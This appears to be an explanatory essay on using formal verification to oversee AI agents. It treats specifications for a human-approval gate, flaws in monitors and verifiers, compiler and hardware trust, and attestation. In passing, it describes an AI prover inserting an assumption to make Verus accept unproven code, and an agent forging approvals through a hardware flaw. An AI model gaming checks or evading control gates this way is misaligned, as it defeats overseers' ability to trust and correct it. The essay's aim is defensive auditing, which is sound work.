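### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, to put ideas like those of the position paper into practice. *Funded projects* puts its funding at £59 million. According to Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

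Both halves of the plan have changed. ARIA abruptly stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for that work into tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers also came to look less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann, who also co-wrote the position paper, is the director. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

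Its first focus is cybersecurity. The May 2026 ARIA call offers £20 million, mostly for three to six teams that will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Each eight-week cycle consists of six weeks of building and proving, one week in which an independent team tries to break the result, and one week of review. ARIA includes the week of attacks because a specification can be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof can fail in use. One of the funded projects, Keystone, is working on the software that serves language models to users. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a failure in this software could shut down the service or break the separation between customers who share a chip.

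ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics. It concedes nothing to Dickson or Hatfield-Dodds, but their objections have less force against the new targets. The call excludes attacks that trick people or tamper with hardware. It covers only attacks that consist of sending bits through wires, and argues that engineers can in principle describe all the ways in which such an attack could work. The programme still funds research on modelling physical and uncertain systems. Ammann agrees with the critics about where the burden falls: as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

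### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

A monitor that reads transcripts is a neural network, so one approach is to prove properties of the network directly. Researchers have mostly proved, about neural networks, that small changes to an input cannot change the output much. For an image classifier, a typical theorem is that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a given amount.

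The simplest method carries ranges of numbers through the network. Take a toy network with one input *x* and output

$$y=\max(0,\,2x-1)-\max(0,\,x-0.5),$$

where a positive *y* means "safe". If *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the first term lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which proves that the answer is "safe" throughout the range. Now let *x* vary from 0.7 to 1.3. The terms lie between 0.4 and 1.6 and between 0.2 and 0.8, so the method can only conclude that *y* is at least −0.4, and the proof fails. In fact *y* never falls below 0.2 on this range. The method loses track of the fact that both terms depend on the same *x*, much as the eBPF verifier did with its buffer. In a deep network this kind of slack can build up from layer to layer.

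An exact method can avoid the slack by considering separately, for each "max", whether its value is zero or positive. Each artificial neuron then doubles the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a solver that avoids most of these cases to prove properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 such neurons, far too many to check every case. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but only for very small changes to the image. Hatfield-Dodds considers a language model with a few billion parameters very small, and says even that is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

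A deception monitor is hard to verify partly because of its size and partly because it is hard to specify which changes to a transcript it should ignore. Changing a pixel slightly rarely changes what a picture shows, but adding the word "not" to a transcript can reverse its meaning. More can be proved when a formula defines the right answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, at picking the largest of a few numbers.

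Proofs about a network that controls a machine can also be more informative. Ammann describes certificates for such systems, including barrier functions. A barrier function assigns each state of the machine a number that is zero or less at the start, is positive in every unsafe state, and never rises as the machine runs. A machine with such a function can therefore never become unsafe. Finding the function may be so hard that researchers train a second neural network to supply it, but checking the three conditions is much easier.

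Rounding error can undermine all of these proofs. Many verifiers treat the numbers in a network as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the sum gives 0 instead of 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images for which a verifier had declared a network robust, and slightly altered copies of them that the network got wrong when it was run. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a switch into a network and used rounding to hide it from the verifier.

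A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always stays inside the range. VeriPhy does its arithmetic this way. The wider ranges make some true statements impossible to prove, but the proofs that succeed also hold for the rounded numbers the machine uses.

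## Does the specification say what was meant?

On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false but compiles without an error, because the lines only define the statement and do not prove it. The statement is too strong because it includes zero, and somebody discovers the mistake when they try to prove it and can't.

A specification can also be too weak. This is the more dangerous mistake for an oversight system, because a proof is then easier to find than it should be, the checker correctly accepts it, and nothing appears wrong.

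### Three faulty specifications for the gate

The folder gate may let a write through only if a person has already approved that write. Written out in full, its formula is

$$\forall w\ \forall t:\quad \mathrm{Write}(w,t)\ \rightarrow\ \exists s:\ (s<t\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Approve}(w,s)).$$

Suppose an engineer types an arrow where the "and" sign belongs:

$$\forall w\ \forall t:\quad \mathrm{Write}(w,t)\ \rightarrow\ \exists s:\ (s<t\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{Approve}(w,s)).$$

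The new formula is true whatever the gate does. Choosing *s* = *t* proves it. No time is earlier than itself, so "*s* < *t*" is false, and an implication with a false premise counts as true. The proof uses no facts about approvals, so it also works for a gate that lets every write through. It is a vacuous proof, meaning a valid proof of a statement that doesn't constrain the program.

Another engineer writes a formula that names the file but not its contents:

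$$\forall w\ \forall t:\quad \mathrm{Write}(w,t)\ \rightarrow\ \exists s<t\ \exists v:\ \mathrm{file}(v)=\mathrm{file}(w)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Approve}(v,s).$$

Under this formula, the bug that makes the gate compare only file names counts as correct behaviour. The same induction as before proves that the buggy gate satisfies the formula, since it passes a write only after finding an approved request for the same file. The proof is not vacuous, because a gate that ignored approvals altogether would violate the formula, but the formula states the wrong requirement.

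The last faulty formula rests on an assumption that never holds. Engineers often restrict a proof to keep it manageable. Suppose they want to leave out the complication of several requests waiting at once. They write *Q*(*t*) for the number of requests in the gate's queue at time *t*, and require

$$\forall w\ \forall t:\quad \mathrm{Write}(w,t)\ \wedge\ Q(t)=0\ \rightarrow\ \exists s<t:\ \mathrm{Approve}(w,s).$$

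But a request stays in the queue until the gate has finished with it, so *Q*(*t*) is at least 1 whenever the gate passes a write. The premise is therefore always false, which makes the formula always true, again even if no write is ever approved. The engineers should have written *Q*(*t*) = 1.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which describes checks on machine-made translations of mathematics into Lean, reports a real case of this sort. The original was an entry about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals in the DLMF, an online reference on mathematical functions. The Lean version assumed that a list of these zeros was complete and in a certain order, and the two assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem had a proof. A translation of the Lean statement back into English had passed as faithful, and someone found the contradiction only when reviewing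 the proof.

AI provers also add assumptions of their own. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Just before the function's last line, the model inserted an assumption stating the property it had to prove. Verus takes assumptions as true, so it accepted the program, and it would have done so even without the loop that checks the numbers. A script can catch this fairly easily by searching the model's output for assumption keywords that were not in the input, but the gate engineers' *Q*(*t*) = 0 has no such keyword to search for.

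### How much "verified" can leave out

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a verifier's approval has little behind it when a language model writes the program. They work at Emergence AI, a company that builds a coding agent called VCG. They distinguish three ways in which verified code can fail:

- The verifier rejects the program.
- The verifier accepts the program, but what it proved has no connection to the specification.
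- The proof does concern the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

Their experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny code can include a postcondition, a claim about the code's result that the verifier must prove. The team rebuilt an earlier system, by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each task. A script then checked whether each program that Dafny accepted had any postconditions, and whether any of them mentioned a property defined in the separate specification.

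| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that mentions the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Roughly nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had proved properties such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about whether its answers are right. The model was probably following the example in the system's prompt, which had no postcondition, only some test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. The programs were mostly good, and 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed that benchmark's basic tests. Dafny's verdict was not wrong, but a customer who heard "99.1% verified"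 would probably have taken it to mean much more than Dafny had proved.

The script behind the bottom row of the table can also misclassify programs. It would fail a program with a meaningful postcondition, such as "the result is twice *x*", if the program didn't mention the separate specification, and it would pass one that mentions a property which is always true. Vempaty and colleagues therefore warn that a missing reference does not by itself make a proof vacuous. An earlier blog post from the same company, Emergence AI's *VCG*, was less cautious. The post, which is about the company's coding agent, describes an internal audit in which about 27% of accepted components failed the same check, and concludes that their proofs were against a "trivially-satisfiable obligation". Vempaty and colleagues call the 27% only a structural rejection rate, which can't be validated without the original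 records.

VCG now rejects every component that fails the check, so the team could examine specifications that the proofs did use. On one benchmark of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Some of these failures may be due to the translation into Rust or to faulty tests, but weak specifications are a likely cause. The paper gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

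Another result suggests that weak specifications are more common than those failure rates imply. On the second Rust benchmark, 1,316 programs had a complete proof and passed all the hidden tests. The team ran further checks on them, including Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong outputs to see which it accepts. Of the 1,316, 535 (40.7%) passed every check. In most of the remaining cases, the program was probably correct and the proof valid, but the specification was flawed.

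A poor specification can make the code worse. Emergence AI says that on several Python test suites, VCG solves 14 to 16 percentage points fewer tasks than the same model does when it writes the code directly. It attributes this partly to the model having seen the benchmarks in training, and partly to specifications that no longer match the task, so that the rest of the system builds and proves the wrong thing.

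All these rates come from one model and short exercises with machine-written specifications, so they do not predict how often a handwritten formula for a gate would be wrong. But they give an outsider good reason to ask exactly what the verifier proved.

### Statements that are hard to read

A Lean expert can spot the zero in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem at a glance, but other statements rest on many definitions. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry that was open when the statement was written. The statement alone needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides.

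The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He thinks the fact that Axiom's system managed to prove the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

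This argument is reasonable for this theorem, though it sounds circular. The theorem is that the list is complete. If a wrong definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. The argument is weaker against a mistake that adds a superfluous entry, since the theorem would still be true. It gives the folder gate almost no support, because each of the three faulty formulas is at least as easy to prove as the right one.

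Sometimes a mismatch is plain to anyone who looks. One of the roughly 38 OpenAI papers whose Lean code does not state the main theorem is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the conjecture in full generality. The theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but not the headline result.

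Even an exact translation keeps any flaws in the original wording. Another OpenAI proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a million-dollar prize question. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". An exact formal version of the prize question would presumably have the same loophole.

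### A checked theorem beside an unchecked argument

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and as Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean version does not confirm the argument in the paper. They reason that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts *some* proof of the theorem, and that proof need not follow the written one. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

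They show this with a school-level example. The theorem is that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That can't be right, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1, while *p*(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). If the user had then announced that Lean had checked the written proof, the announcement would have been false, although the theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound.

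In the Navier–Stokes case the differences are subtler. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different method. Neither change invalidates the final theorem, since Lean has checked the whole proof. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's sharper lemma can't cite the Lean code as evidence for it.

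OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. One can fairly read that as a claim about the main theorems and not about every intermediate estimate. On that reading, Bastounis and colleagues have not shown the description to be false, but their warning still holds for readers who assume the Lean code verifies the whole paper.

The same confusion could arise in a safety case. Suppose the payroll company explains in English that its gate is safe because each approval works only once, and attaches a machine-checked proof of the gate's formula. The formula allows an approval to work many times, so the proof does not support the explanation. A reviewer who accepts the explanation is relying on a claim that no program checked.

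One remedy is to check the text in small pieces. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks a written proof into single steps and translates each one into Lean. It treats the result as strong evidence only if the formal claim concerns the same step and faithfully expresses it. A person or a model still has to judge whether the claim meets both conditions.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can make this judgement for every possible text. A text may define a number as "the smallest *n* such that" something holds, when no such *n* exists. Checking whether one exists can be harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no computer can solve in general. This rules out a perfect translator for all of mathematics, but it doesn't prevent a correct translation of one short formula about a gate.

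In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta's paper counted 56% of the target statements in one of the books as formalised. Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

### How to audit a specification

The most direct method is to read the formula together with every definition behind it. The gate's formula looks the same whether Approve(*w*, *s*) means "the gate received an approval of exactly this request" or "the gate received an approval for this file". With the looser definition, the correct formula means the same as the one that ignores contents. The definition of a write also needs checking, including whether it covers deleting or renaming a file.

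Some traps lie deeper, in the libraries. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Bastounis and colleagues use it to build a Lean proof about a number that does not exist, which Lean accepts because the function silently supplies the 0. The same thing could happen to the gate. Suppose an engineer defines first(*w*) as the earliest time at which the gate received an approval of *w*, and writes

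$$\forall w\ \forall t:\quad \mathrm{Write}(w,t)\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{first}(w)<t.$$

The specification allows a write that nobody ever approves, as long as it happens after time 0. If nobody approved *w*, the set of approval times is empty, so the library function that computes first(*w*) returns 0. In English the specification is "every write comes after its first approval", which sounds right, so only a reader who looks up the library function will notice the problem.

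People can read this closely only if there isn't too much text. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics papers into Lean, puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements into one compact file. The proofs can run to over a hundred thousand lines, but people can skip them because Lean checks them.

An auditor can also try to prove facts that ought to follow from the specification. For the gate, one obvious fact is that if nobody has approved anything, nothing gets through. This follows in one step from the correct formula, but not from the formula with the misplaced arrow, the one about the queue or the one with first(*w*), since all three allow a history in which nobody approves anything and writes still go through. The auditor must derive the fact from the formula alone, without using the gate's code, because a well-written gate would hide the formula's weakness. The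 formula about file names passes this test because it requires some approval. The auditor needs a sharper fact to expose it, such as that approval of one text never lets a different text through. The method therefore depends on the auditor thinking of the right facts.

It can be easier to look for an example that meets the specification but is plainly wrong. Suppose that at 9:00 the manager approves a corrected typo in the salary file, and at 9:05 the gate passes a version that doubles somebody's pay. The formula about file names allows this. A solver can search for such histories if the auditor can write a formula for what makes them bad. Post2Exe applies the same idea to ordinary programs by testing the postcondition on wrong outputs.

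This method finds a fault even in the gate's *correct* formula. In January the manager approves a new version of the salary file. Several people get raises during the year. In December the agent sends the January version again, and the gate lets it through, which wipes out the raises. The formula is satisfied, because an approval of exactly that request came earlier. Agenra, the permission system described earlier, avoids the problem by letting each approval work only once. For the folder gate, a stricter formula would compare two counts:

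$$\forall w\ \forall t:\quad \#\{u\le t:\mathrm{Write}(w,u)\}\ \le\ \#\{s<t:\mathrm{Approve}(w,s)\}.$$

By any time *t*, the gate may have passed *w* at most as often as people had approved it.

The auditor should try harmless examples too. A gate that refuses every request satisfies all the formulas so far. It would keep the payroll records safe, but the staff would soon switch it off. A complete specification must also require that approved writes go through.

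The auditor can also damage the program on purpose and see whether it still verifies. In this case, the auditor deletes the gate's search for an approval and runs the prover again. If the prover succeeds, the specification does not depend on the most important thing the gate does. The formulas with the arrow and the queue fail this test. The one with first(*w*) passes, because the damaged gate could let a write through before the first approval of that write arrives, which the formula forbids. The formula about file names also passes, but it fails when the change is smaller, because a gate that compares names instead of whole requests still verifies. A plainly bad gate that still verifies is more informative than an old proof that breaks, since the proof may break merely because it refers to a deleted line.

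*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a related test that changes the theorem's conclusion instead of the program. It replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. This test would catch a proof of the queue formula that simply derives a contradiction from *Q*(*t*) = 0. It would miss the arrow formula, because that proof uses the form of the conclusion when it chooses *s* = *t*. A simpler test for such cases is to check whether Lean's most basic automatic methods can prove the statement unaided. The project's tests are deliberately strict, to favor false alarms over missed errors, and the paper acknowledges that none of them is perfect.

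Finally, two people can write the specification separately and compare the results. Suppose one engineer writes the gate's original formula and the other writes the version that counts approvals. A solver searching for a history on which the two formulas disagree would quickly find one approval followed by two identical writes. This history doesn't show which formula is right, but the payroll manager can say, without reading any logic, whether one approval may cover both writes.

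The comparison does not reveal mistakes that both engineers make. If both start from the sentence about writes to the protected folder, both may forget about deletion. Two specifications from the same AI model would presumably share even more mistakes. It is better to give the second engineer only the purpose, which is that nobody's payroll record should change or disappear without a person's consent.

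## Is the running program the one that was proved?

A proof about the folder gate concerns a mathematical description of its code, but the company runs a file of machine instructions on a particular computer. Even if the specification is right and the proof is valid, the file may behave differently from the description. The company may also be running a different file from the one the auditor saw.

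### From source code to instructions

If the engineers wrote the gate in C, the proof assumes that the proof tool interprets the code the same way the compiler does. C leaves some details to the compiler, such as whether a plain `char`, a one-byte number, ranges from 0 to 255 or from −128 to 127. The byte that means 200 in the first range means −56 in the second, so a comparison could be true in the proof but false on the machine.

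The specification passes through a front end too. Part of Lean translates ordinary Lean into the kernel's language, and the Ethereum Foundation discusses this part in an account of what its verification work takes on trust. A bug there can't make the kernel accept a false statement, but it could result in the kernel checking a valid proof of the wrong statement.

An auditor can look for such mismatches by running the real program on many inputs and comparing the results with the description. Cai and colleagues tested their verified certificate checker, Keel, on about 64 million deliberately altered certificates. This tested the proof's assumption that a real compiler and real memory behave as the team's model of C predicts. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same test exposed five of the 13 bugs in the unverified checker that Keel replaces.

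Compilers have bugs too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert, a C compiler from 2005, did much better because it has a machine-checked proof that its output does what the C program does. The bugs they found in it were in parts the proof did not cover, and they found no wrong code in a later version after about six years of processor time. If the gate's engineers used an ordinary compiler, the auditor can build the gate with two unrelated compilers and compare how the two builds behave.

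The gate also calls libraries, for instance to compare a request with the recorded approvals. The proof may assume that the library's comparison works, but the instructions that carry it out vary between computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) examines `strcmp`, a standard routine for comparing texts. In glibc, the usual C library on Linux, the version chosen for Leip's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. In a simpler library, compiled for the open RISC-V processor design, the routine has 14 instructions. The auditor therefore needs the exact library versions and should test the routine on the kind of processor the company uses. One test should include a zero byte, because `strcmp` treats it as the end of the text. A gate that relied on `strcmp` would treat two requests as equal if they differed only after that byte.

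### Operating system, hardware and settings

The gate depends on the operating system to keep the agent's programs out of its memory. Few operating systems have been proved to do this. seL4 is one, and its developers publish a list of what the proofs assume, including that the hardware, the start-up code and some handwritten assembly code are correct. Devices that write directly to memory must be switched off or trusted. The list also included the compiler until 2013, when Sewell, Myreen and Klein showed that the instructions in the compiled kernel match the C code.

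A list like this shows an auditor where bugs are likely. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that handles the network and the disk. One proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but a real network can. The team then built a toolkit to test these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For the folder gate, similar tests would deliver an approval twice, fill the disk, or kill the gate just after it records an approval.

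Processors have security flaws too. *RISCover* (2025) describes an automatic search for such flaws in commercial RISC-V chips whose designs are secret. GhostWrite, a flaw disclosed in 2024, let any program on certain T-Head chips write anywhere in physical memory. An agent on such a machine could insert its own approval into the gate's records, and the proof about the gate's code would still be valid. Auditors can't look inside a chip, but they can check its model and firmware against published flaws and run programs that test whether it follows the official description.

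The last assumption is that the settings are correct. If the gate's settings file names the wrong folder, the payroll records have no protection. This is probably the easiest assumption to test. The auditor logs in with the agent's account and tries an unapproved write to a harmless file in the real folder. The test must run on the live system, because a test copy may have different settings.

### Proofs about the compiled file

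Engineers can avoid having to trust the compiler by proving properties of the compiled program directly. This is tedious because a line of C can become many instructions, but that matters less when an untrusted prover does the work. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed AGORA, a service in which untrusted parties supply claims about a compiled program and small trusted components validate them. AI models have since made much larger proofs practical.

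Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the company's project with Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. The team reused the libraries' fuzz harnesses instead of writing specifications. These harnesses are small programs that feed random data to a library to try to make it crash. Fuzzing can test only some inputs, but Claude proved that for *every* input under 64 MB, the compiled program finishes normally, with no illegal memory access and no failed check. Some harnesses check more, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. The work covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

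Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines and list what remained trusted:

- The harness and the theorem must express the right idea of correctness.
- The formal models of RISC-V and Linux must match the real ones.
- The checker in Rocq, the proof assistant used, must be sound, and so must the computer it runs on.

The guarantees apply to fewer programs than the figure of 123 suggests, because they cover only single-threaded, self-contained RISC-V programs with a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Leip quotes, that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc. An x86 build of a library is a different file, so the proof does not apply to it. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version, so users of the old version get no guarantee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic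 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes. Lim and colleagues count 32 libraries with public proofs, so outsiders can't recheck the rest.

Their main objection is that a harness usually calls a library in one fixed way. In their example, a small library reads a stream of data in pieces. Its harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof that this sequence never goes wrong is correct. But the library limits each read to the length of the whole stream instead of the length remaining. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. A harness that sent the folder gate a single request would similarly miss faults that appear only on later requests.

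Across 29 of the libraries, the fuzz harnesses refer to 22.1% of the available functions on average. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write broader harnesses, which refer to 89.3% and call the functions in any permitted order. They have not proved these harnesses safe and offer them as challenges for others. The proofs would be harder, because the prover must find a fact that stays true after any number of calls, such as that the reading position never passes the end of the stream.

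Other teams have extended proofs to more of the machine. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small operating system, with the help of Claude Code. The theorem covers the exact bytes of the compiled system, running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer that includes several cores, a disk and power failures. It implies, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The work took 102 days and exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal model of RISC-V, so an auditor should not assume such models are correct. The theorem does not rule out one program learning another's data, so if the folder gate ran on xv6 and accepted approvals that carry a secret code, the agent might still discover the code.

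Leip's company, Zellic, is working on x86 programs that use glibc. Its first published proof covers a whole run of one such program, but assumes that the program runs on the same processor as Zellic's test machine, that memory requests to the kernel never fail, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. A payroll company would have to check that each assumption holds on its own computer.

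According to *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million lines and reports that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library. The app on a user's phone is therefore not the program that was proved, though the two presumably share important code.

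The one-person project in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* extended verification further down, to the design of a chip. Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to the first design files. No general tool could bring the later circuit descriptions into Lean, so a solver compared them. It searched for an input on which two versions of a circuit give different outputs. If there is none, the versions are equivalent. Three AI agents each built one of the chain's three checkers. The checkers disagreed twice, and the project resolved both cases by comparing the files byte by byte.

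The chain covered some parts of the chip to a lower standard than others. In the design first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) came from files that Lean's kernel had checked, and AI agents had written the circuit code for the other 614. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027, so nobody has tested the physical chip yet.

### Is it the file the auditor saw?

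In 2024 a developer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems. The script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public source repository, so someone who audited only the repository would have missed it.

Reproducible builds defend against this. The developers remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as timestamps, so that the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. The auditor builds the gate independently and compares the resulting file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the hash of the company's file. Matching hashes show that the company's file came from the audited source, unless both sides used the same corrupted compiler, an attack Ken Thompson described in 1984.

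This works for the gate's code but is rarely practical for a monitor model. Training uses many chips at once, and they may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. Developers can instead use signed records for models. A build service signs a statement of which source and steps produced a file with a given hash, but the auditor has to trust the service. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing AI models. A signature on a model shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but doesn't show how it was trained.

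An auditor can use hardware attestation to check which file is running, which neither method shows. The processor calculates the hash of the software as it loads. The auditor sends a random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash together, using a key built into the chip. The company can't reuse an old answer, because the number is new each time.

Apple has used attestation on a large AI system since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute servers run AI models for iPhones, and a phone sends data only to a server that attests that it is running software listed in a public log. Apple does this to protect users' privacy, but an auditor could use the same method to check what software a gate or a monitor is running.

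Attestation is weakest when the computer's owner is the party under audit. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from a server's processor using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. With such a key, a company could sign a false report. It could also run the audited gate, attest to it truthfully, and let the agent write to the folder by another route. To prevent that, the engineers can encrypt the folder and release the decryption key only to a machine that attests to running the audited gate.

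Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the processor. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach to each action a short proof that it satisfies a formal policy. The method turns the policy into arithmetic in which zero means "true". Suppose the policy requires a request's file number *f* and contents hash *h* to equal the approved values *f*′ and *h*′. This becomes

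$$(f-f')^2+(h-h')^2=0.$$

Squares are never negative, so the sum of the squared differences is zero only if both pairs match. If the files match but the hashes are 52 and 49, the sum is 9 and the request fails. "Or" is expressed as multiplication, because a product is zero when either factor is zero. A cryptographic system then proves that the result is zero, and anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation and, if necessary, without seeing the payroll data.

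More general tools, called zkVMs, run an ordinary program and prove that it produced a given output. They are complicated enough to have bugs. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) presents a program that runs the same code on many zkVMs and looks for disagreements. The worst bugs it is meant to find would let someone prove a false result.

Researchers have also tried cryptographic proofs on language models. In 2024 the system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had computed an output correctly, which is much too slow for a monitor that must approve each action before it happens. The company could instead commit to a log of the monitor's verdicts, then produce proofs only for those the auditor picks at random.

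## What if the proof checker is wrong?

A proof about the folder gate is only as trustworthy as the program that checked it. If an unsound checker accepts a proof of "0 = 1", a prover can use that contradiction to get any other claim accepted, including that a gate with no approval check is safe.

Lean's kernel had very few known bugs of this kind until the summer of 2026, when people started using powerful AI models to look for them.

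### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A sequence can start with any positive whole number. If a number in the sequence is even, the next number is half of it. If it is odd, the next number is three times it plus one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the sequence always reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound checker accepts, and reported it. The Lean developers posted a fix an hour later. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains what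 went wrong.

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested types. A programmer can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, which puts the type being defined inside another type, "list". The kernel makes a copy of "list" for trees and checks the copy. Some types have a parameter that their contents never use, called a phantom parameter. When the kernel copied such a type, it dropped this parameter and so never checked it. Kumar's proof had a malformed expression as that parameter, which made the kernel accept a proof of "False".

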